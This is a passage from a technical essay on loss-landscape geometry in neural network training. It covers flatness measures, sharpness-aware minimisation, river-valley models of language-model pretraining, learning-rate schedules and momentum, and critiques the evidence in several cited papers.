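In the third case, something other than flatness must explain the success. One of their counterexamples uses inputs with coordinates ±1 and neurons with biases. The main theorems of Vardhan and colleagues assume Gaussian inputs and no biases, so the two results do not conflict.

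### Training explicitly for flatness

Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), introduced in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization* (2020), tries to minimise the highest loss within a small distance ρ of the current parameters. At each step it moves a distance ρ uphill along the gradient, computes a new gradient there, and uses it to update the original parameters. Wen, Ma and Li prove that, for small η and ρ, full-batch SAM moves along Γ towards lower sharpness, whereas SAM with one example per step moves towards a smaller trace of the Hessian. Both proofs rely on the gradient aligning with the top eigenvector of the relevant Hessian, which need not happen for batch sizes in between. SAM often improves test accuracy, but the third case above shows that this improvement need not come from flatness.

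### Measures that rescaling cannot change

Another reply to the rescaling objection is to measure curvature relative to the size of the weights. The adaptive trace multiplies each diagonal entry of the Hessian by the square of the corresponding parameter and sums the products. In the running example this gives 2x²y², which is 2 everywhere on the hyperbola, as it should be, since all points on the hyperbola compute the same function.

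But a measure can be unchanged by rescaling and still rank solutions wrongly. In the diagonal network, when at least one of uⱼ and vⱼ is zero for each j, the adaptive trace is 4Σwⱼ². For the two solutions in the earlier table, it is 4 for the true coefficients and 3 for the wrong ones. The ordinary trace ranks them correctly.

*Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD Toward Flat Minima* (Ahmed, Sarmah and Dutta, 2026) proposes a measure that also stays the same under more general changes of coordinates. This measure, Riemannian sharpness, is tr(G⁻¹H), where G is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly small parameter changes affect the network's predicted probabilities. At a minimum, a smooth change of coordinates transforms G and H in the same way, so its effects cancel.

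For squared error, with the usual assumption of Gaussian noise of variance one, G equals H at every point of Γ. G then has no inverse, because the tangent directions have eigenvalue zero. If we invert G only in the normal directions, the Riemannian sharpness is the number of those directions. This number is the same at every point of Γ where the constraints are independent, so it cannot distinguish between such points even when they compute different functions. Ahmed and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that G is invertible, which does not hold on a manifold of exact fits.

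In their experiments, they approximate G by its diagonal and add a small constant to avoid division by zero. They acknowledge that this estimate is only approximately invariant. The table shows their results for SGD with η = 0.01, averaged over three runs.

| Data | Batch size | Test accuracy | Estimated Riemannian sharpness | Ordinary trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 32 | 98.5% | 388 | 0.8 |
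| MNIST | 128 | 98.1% | 12,285 | 24.6 |
| MNIST | 512 | 97.7% | 71,656 | 143.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 32 | 77.3% | 128,412 | 299.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 128 | 80.3% | 386,247 | 825.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 512 | 76.6% | 802,797 | 1,658.8 |

On MNIST, flatter solutions were more accurate. On CIFAR-10, the middle batch size gave the highest accuracy, but when the learning rate varied instead, the solution with the lowest Riemannian sharpness also had the lowest accuracy, 60.9%. The paper attributes this to unstable training.

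Riemannian sharpness also adds little to the ordinary trace here. In every row it is roughly 430 to 500 times the ordinary trace, and both measures rank the runs identically. They rank Adam and SGD differently on CIFAR-10, where Adam had lower Riemannian sharpness (226,738 against 386,247) but slightly lower accuracy (79.4% against 80.3%). Adam's ordinary trace was higher than SGD's, so only the ordinary trace ranked the two correctly.

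The paper's theoretical bound on the gap between test and training loss doesn't support its conclusion either. The Riemannian sharpness is in the denominator of the printed formula, so the bound gets looser as the sharpness falls, whereas Ahmed and colleagues say it is tighter for flatter minimisers.

### Does the size of the perturbation matter?

The Hessian describes the loss only very close to a minimiser. Cheng and colleagues compared it with a measure of how much the training loss rises when each weight is changed at random, typically by about half its size. They paired each sharpness measure with a measure of complexity, such as the length of the parameter vector. A trained network that is lower than another on both measures should have a smaller gap between test and training loss, and they counted how often this prediction failed.

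For a ResNet18 without batch normalisation (which rescales activations during training), the prediction failed for 49.5% of such pairs when it was based on the adaptive trace at the minimiser and the length of the parameter vector. With large perturbations, it failed for 3.4%. For a similar VGG13 network, the failure rate fell from 61.0% to 3.0%. Replacing the trace with the largest eigenvalue usually made much less difference than changing the size of the perturbation.

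Some of the success comes from the complexity measure. When Cheng and colleagues used the size of the network's outputs instead of its weights, the ResNet18 failure rate was already 4.1% with the adaptive trace, and large perturbations lowered it to 1.5%. In a WideResNet without batch normalisation, the same combination failed for 31.3% of pairs even with large perturbations.

These results weaken the link between movement along Γ and generalisation. The drift under label noise lowers the curvature at Γ, but in many of these networks the loss much further away predicted generalisation better than that curvature did. The loss can have low curvature at a minimiser and still rise steeply a short distance away, and the theorems about the drift do not rule this out.

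## Does the picture hold for language models?

In pretraining, the long first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a large body of text. The parameters never fit all the text, so their path cannot lie near a manifold of zero-loss points. It may still lie near a surface where the loss is lowest across the steep directions but keeps falling along the others.

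### Why pretraining never reaches Γ

A model with 124 million parameters trained on 25 billion tokens has about 200 training tokens per parameter. Even if each token imposed only one constraint, the number of constraints N would far exceed the number of parameters D, and the dimension count D − N would be negative. Most of the text appears only once, so each step uses mostly new examples, and training lowers the expected loss on similar text rather than the loss on a fixed set of examples.

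Text is also partly unpredictable. Many words can follow "I am", and no parameters can give all of them probability one, so the lowest possible cross-entropy is above zero. In a GPT-2 run described below, the loss ended near 3.15, so the geometric mean of the probabilities given to the correct tokens was about 4%.

Language models are also trained with optimisers that most of the theorems about Γ don't cover. The usual choice is Adam, but several recent large models, including Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4, used Muon, according to *AMUSE* (Kim, Shin and colleagues, 2026). Muon makes the singular values of each weight matrix's momentum roughly equal before using it to update the weights.

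### A valley floor instead of a set of minimisers

*Understanding Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rates* (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2024) proposes replacing Γ with a curve called the river. The gradient at every point on the river points in the Hessian's flattest direction. All the other eigenvalues must be positive and clearly larger than the eigenvalue for that direction, and the river must turn slowly. A loss surface that contains such a curve is called a river valley. Each point on the river is a minimum across the valley but not along it. Berthier's g + εh model describes a similar surface.

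The gradient pulls iterates towards the valley floor as it did towards Γ. If the loss at distance x from the floor exceeds the loss on the floor by ½ax², the squared gradient across the valley is a²x², which is 2a times the excess. The PL inequality therefore holds for the excess loss, though not for the total loss. Iterates can stay close to the floor and move along it, but they do not converge to a point while the floor slopes.

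Wen and colleagues prove that gradient flow comes close to the river and then follows it nearly as fast as a flow restricted to the river. They prove a similar result for gradient descent with small steps. For noisy steps, their proof covers only a straight river with no noise in the river's direction.

If the river were one-dimensional, a model with 124 million parameters would have 123,999,999 steep directions. Wen and colleagues also define a higher-dimensional valley floor, but they leave its dynamics to future work.

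### The two-variable model

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Thermodynamic Laws for Large Language Model Training*, reduce the valley to two variables:

L(x, y) = c(y) + ½a(y)x²

Here c(y) is the height of the floor and a(y) is the curvature of the walls. If the gradient noise across the valley has variance ν², the variance of x settles at ην²/(a(2 − ηa)), as calculated earlier for Γ. The average excess loss is then

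ην²/(2(2 − ηa)) ≈ ην²/4

when ηa is small. Steeper walls hold x closer to the floor but make each displacement cost more, so the curvature cancels. Every steep direction adds the same amount if the noise is equally strong in each. (The theorem of Wen and colleagues prints ην²/2 per direction, twice the value that this calculation gives.)

The speed along the floor is also proportional to η. In an example with a = 1, ν = 1 and c(y) = −0.01y, training starts on the floor at y = 0, where the loss is zero.

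| | η = 0.1 | η = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Height of the floor after 1,000 steps | −0.010 | −0.001 |
| Average excess loss | 0.026 | 0.0025 |
| Average total loss | 0.016 | 0.0015 |
| Total loss 180 steps later | −0.008, with decay | 0.001, without decay |

After 1,000 steps, the run with the larger learning rate has travelled ten times as far but has a much higher loss. A short learning-rate decay then removes most of the excess loss, because the parameters settle quickly along steep directions.

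Liu and colleagues derive the fastest such decay by choosing the learning rate that most reduces the variance of x at each step. At the first step, the variance stays the same if η is unchanged or set to zero, and falls most if η is halved. η then falls roughly in proportion to 1/t. In the example, it is 1/(20 + t) at step t of the decay, and 180 steps bring the excess down to the level of a constant η = 0.01.

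This is the reasoning behind the warmup-stable-decay schedule (WSD), which raises the learning rate gradually, holds it constant for most of training and lowers it at the end. The loss typically falls slowly while the learning rate is constant and sharply during the decay. The older cosine schedule lowers the learning rate throughout, so the length of training has to be fixed in advance.

If the curvature changes along the valley, the oscillation also pushes the iterates towards wider parts, with an average force of ¼ην²a′/a. Noise of equal strength in all directions causes the same drift along Γ, but in this valley the drift competes with the slope of the floor. In the example with η = 0.1, the iterates would stop advancing along a valley whose curvature doubled every 1.7 units.

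Liu and colleagues tested the model on GPT-2 small, which has 124 million parameters, using Adam and the OpenWebText collection of web pages. The learning rate rose for 2,000 steps, stayed at 0.0006 for 7,000 and fell to a final value η_min over the last 1,000. For the larger values of η_min, the validation loss was 3.145 + 110η_min, so ending at 0.0006 instead of a much lower rate raised the loss by about 0.066. The loss was lowest when η_min was about 0.00005 rather than zero, which fits the prediction that decaying the rate too fast leaves some directions unsettled.

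From the slope of 110, they estimate that the model has about 5 million steep directions, or 4% of its parameters. This estimate treats Adam as using only the sign of each gradient and assumes equal noise in every steep direction. If it is roughly right, the floor has about 119 million dimensions.

They also compared runs with constant-phase learning rates of 0.0003, 0.0006 and 0.0012 that all ended at 0.0006. In the valley model, the sum of the learning rates measures distance along the floor. At equal sums the losses were similar, but slightly lower for the smaller learning rates, which is expected if the valley narrows a little. All these runs were short, so they provide little evidence about later training.

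### Why text might produce a valley

Wen and colleagues suggest that the valley comes from differences in how predictable tokens are. In their toy language, each city has its own distribution of residents' names, and the model learns a separate set of scores for each city. At the optimum, the trace of the Hessian of a city's loss is 1 − ΣPⱼ², where Pⱼ is the probability of the j-th name. The trace is 0.5 for two equally likely names, but only about 0.02 for names with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01. Unpredictable names therefore create the valley's steep walls, and predictable names create its floor. If a name is certain, raising its score always lowers the loss, so the floor keeps sloping downwards without reaching a minimum.

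They then fine-tuned a pretrained GPT-2 on sentences about such cities, with either a constant or a decaying learning rate. Decay lowered the loss more for cities with more varied names, with a rank correlation of 0.388. On the most predictable cities, the average loss was slightly higher with decay than without. This fits the idea that a model learns predictable facts faster at a high learning rate.

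### The loss between checkpoints

The original evidence for a valley in a real language model came from interpolation. Wen and colleagues trained a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 on OpenWebText at a constant learning rate and saved it after 20 and 25 billion tokens. On the straight line between the two checkpoints, the loss fell and then rose again. They also started a second run from the 20-billion-token checkpoint and decayed the learning rate over the next 5 billion tokens. On the straight line between the start and end of that run, the loss fell smoothly throughout.

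Belloni, Noci and Orvieto (2026), in *Universal Dynamics of Warmup Stable Decay*, repeated the test on a transformer language model and a convolutional network. The language model had 160 million parameters and was trained on about 3 billion tokens. The convolutional network had 334,000 parameters and was trained on CIFAR-10 for 50 passes, too few to fit the data perfectly. Both used AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay. Both gave the same two shapes as GPT-2, so whatever causes them is not specific to text or to transformers.

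Sharpness rose during the decay in both networks. The two-variable model with constant curvature does not predict this, but the edge of stability could explain it, since a lower learning rate allows higher sharpness. Curvature along the direction of movement was also higher early in the decay than just before it.

Belloni and colleagues then looked for the main direction of travel in each phase using principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most. The first component captured at least about 40% of the variance in each phase, which they took as a sign that each phase has its own dominant direction. This is weak evidence for a river, because a random walk in many dimensions also produces a large first component. The variances of its components are proportional to 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, so the first captures 6/π², or about 61%, of the total.

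### An ordinary bowl gives the same pictures

The interpolation results have a similar weakness. Consider a quadratic bowl with a single isolated minimum, in which noise keeps the iterates at an average excess loss E. Two checkpoints far apart in time are at independent random positions around the minimum. At a fraction α of the way between them, the average excess is

E(α² + (1 − α)²)

This equals E at both ends and E/2 in the middle. If the second checkpoint has decayed to the minimum, the excess is E(1 − α)², which falls smoothly. So a bowl without a river reproduces both shapes.

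In language models, a longer constant phase lowers the loss reached after a decay. A bowl in equilibrium cannot explain this, because once the noise has settled, extending the constant phase would not help. Wen and colleagues trained models of 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters with decays ending at 50, 100 and 200 billion tokens, returning directly to the high learning rate after each decay. The validation losses were within 0.006 of those from separate cosine runs tuned for each length. So progress continued from one phase to the next, and raising the learning rate again did not destroy it.

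But training would also keep improving in a bowl with a wide range of curvatures, because the flattest directions take longest to settle. Such a bowl is a valley with a straight floor, like ½(1000x² + y²), the example used to explain the subspace-projection experiments. The schedule results are therefore evidence for fast and slow directions, but not for a particular curved surface.

Belloni and colleagues found evidence for another explanation, which does not require a valley. At nearly every point they sampled after warmup, the negative gradient pointed at least partly towards the final parameters, as it would for a convex loss. Schaipp and others had earlier found that a bound from convex optimisation closely resembles the loss curves of WSD.

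### Testing whether the iterates are already on the floor

Decaying the learning rate can also test whether the iterates are above the floor. If a brief decay from a small learning rate lowers the loss sharply, they were above it. Song, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Through the River*, used this test on schedule-free AdamW, which keeps the learning rate constant after warmup. The method maintains a fast-moving point and a running average of its positions. It computes each gradient at a point between the two, and people use the average as the model.

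In one experiment, a 124-million-parameter transformer was trained on 6 billion tokens, and the learning rate was lowered from 0.0001 to zero in short runs from saved checkpoints. This decay sharply reduced the loss for ordinary AdamW at a constant learning rate. It hardly changed the loss for well-tuned schedule-free AdamW, which computed the gradient at a point chosen with a weight of 0.95 on the average of past positions. With weights of 0.1 or 0.5, the decay helped again, because the average then gave too much weight to old positions.

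Their illustration adds a slope to the running example:

½(xy − 1)² + log(1 + e⁻ˣ)

The valley floor lies near the hyperbola xy = 1, and the loss along it falls as x grows. From (2, 0.5) onwards, the valley walls also get steeper as x grows. The point where the method computes gradients oscillated across the floor, while the average followed the floor closely when the weight was high.

Kim and colleagues applied the same probe to Muon in a 124-million-parameter model. Learning-rate decay and weight averaging each substantially improved Muon run at a constant learning rate, but barely improved AMUSE. AMUSE is a schedule-free version of Muon that computes gradients at a point that gradually moves closer to the averaged weights. In a 720-million-parameter model, it matched Muon's final performance in about a third fewer steps.

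Kim and colleagues attribute Muon's speed to larger steps in the flat directions, but the measurements supporting this in the main text come from a three-layer network trained on 5,000 MNIST images. The probe measures only how much excess loss a decay can remove, and averaging would also remove excess loss in a bowl-shaped loss landscape.

### What momentum changes

Lu, Bian and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding Momentum Acceleration in River-Valley Loss Landscape*, prove how momentum affects travel along a river without gradient noise. They use a form of momentum that multiplies each new gradient by 1 − β, so the total effect of a gradient stays proportional to η whatever the value of β. If M is the largest curvature and the river is very flat and turns slowly, gradient descent can follow it with learning rates up to about

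(1 + β)/(1 − β) × 2/M

With β = 0.9, this is 19 times the limit without momentum. At a fixed learning rate, momentum hardly changes the speed along the river. It speeds up training by making larger learning rates stable.

They tested this on a 20-million-parameter language model trained on TinyStories, a dataset of simple stories with about 0.5 billion tokens. These are the final losses for SGD with momentum, after a decay over the last 15% of training:

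| β | Training loss, η = 0.1 | Training loss, η = 1 | Validation loss, η = 0.1 | Validation loss, η = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.867 | diverged | 2.066 | diverged |
| 0.9 | 1.843 | 1.594 | 2.065 | 1.781 |
| 0.95 | 1.840 | 1.602 | 2.073 | 1.783 |

The largest stable learning rate increases with momentum, as the theory predicts, but by less than predicted. The curve that Lu and colleagues fit to their measurements rises only about 4.6-fold between β = 0 and β = 0.9. Mini-batch noise may be one reason, since the stability limits for noisy training described earlier imply that momentum gives almost no gain when noise dominates. With Adam, the largest stable learning rate also rose at first as the momentum parameter increased, then fell as the parameter approached 1.

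### How the curvature changes during pretraining

The valley model usually treats the shape of the walls as fixed or slowly changing. In *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) measured how this shape changes in models of 93 and 170 million parameters, trained with AdamW on web text. The sharpness jumped after the first update, then fell steeply during early training. This is the opposite of the progressive sharpening seen in smaller networks. When they shortened the warmup to 16 steps, the loss spiked and then stalled, because the learning rate was already high while the surface was still sharp. Over most of the range they tested, doubling the peak learning rate doubled the best warmup length.

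Later in training, the noise mattered more. The larger model trained for 20,480 steps with batches of between 0.49 and 7.8 million tokens. Larger batches reached a lower loss, while smaller ones ended at parameters around which the loss rose more gently. Dividing the learning rate by 16 had almost the same effect as multiplying the batch size by 16, and so did dividing the learning rate by four while multiplying the batch size by four. Dividing the learning rate by four alone gave a different loss curve. The ratio of learning rate to batch size, η/B, therefore seems to control this stage.

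That result fits the SGD version of the valley model, in which the excess loss is proportional to η/B. It fits the sign-based approximation to Adam less well, because there the excess is proportional to η times the standard deviation of the noise, or η/√B, so a 16-fold larger batch should be equivalent to a four-fold smaller learning rate. The estimate of 5 million steep directions relies on the same sign-based approximation.

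Zhou and colleagues explain the late stage differently. In their account, noise determines which of several separate basins training ends up in. Their formula weights each basin by its depth and the determinant of its Hessian. The determinant must be positive, but it is zero on a manifold of minimisers, so the formula does not apply there. It also does not describe movement along a sloping valley floor.

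The pictures of wide and narrow basins show the loss along one random direction. For a Gaussian random direction, the average curvature is the trace of the Hessian, so a wider curve indicates a smaller trace. We cannot tell from the curve whether there is a manifold of minimisers, or what its dimension is.

### Telling a valley from an artefact of slicing

A better test would briefly train the points on an interpolation line before measuring the loss. One could save a series of checkpoints, decay the learning rate from each, and place new points on the lines between neighbouring results. Each new point would then take k steps of nearly noise-free gradient descent with a small learning rate η. These steps bring the point close to the minimum along directions with curvature well above 1/(ηk) and hardly move it along much flatter ones.

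If the valley floor is continuous, the settled points should form a path along which the loss falls steadily and the gradient lies almost entirely in the flat directions. If the checkpoints belong to separate valleys, there should be a jump between the places where neighbouring points settle. The straight-line experiments cannot distinguish these cases, because a straight line between two points on a curved floor can also pass over the walls, where the loss is higher.

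Repeating the test with different values of k would show whether steep and flat directions are distinct. If there is a clear gap between their curvatures, the loss should drop quickly at first and then, over a wide range of k, fall only at the slow rate set by the floor. If the curvatures are instead spread evenly over many orders of magnitude, there would be no such break, and the dimension of the floor would depend on the chosen k. The number of steep directions must also stay the same along the path for the floor to be a smooth surface of fixed dimension, just as the Hessian's rank must stay constant on Γ.
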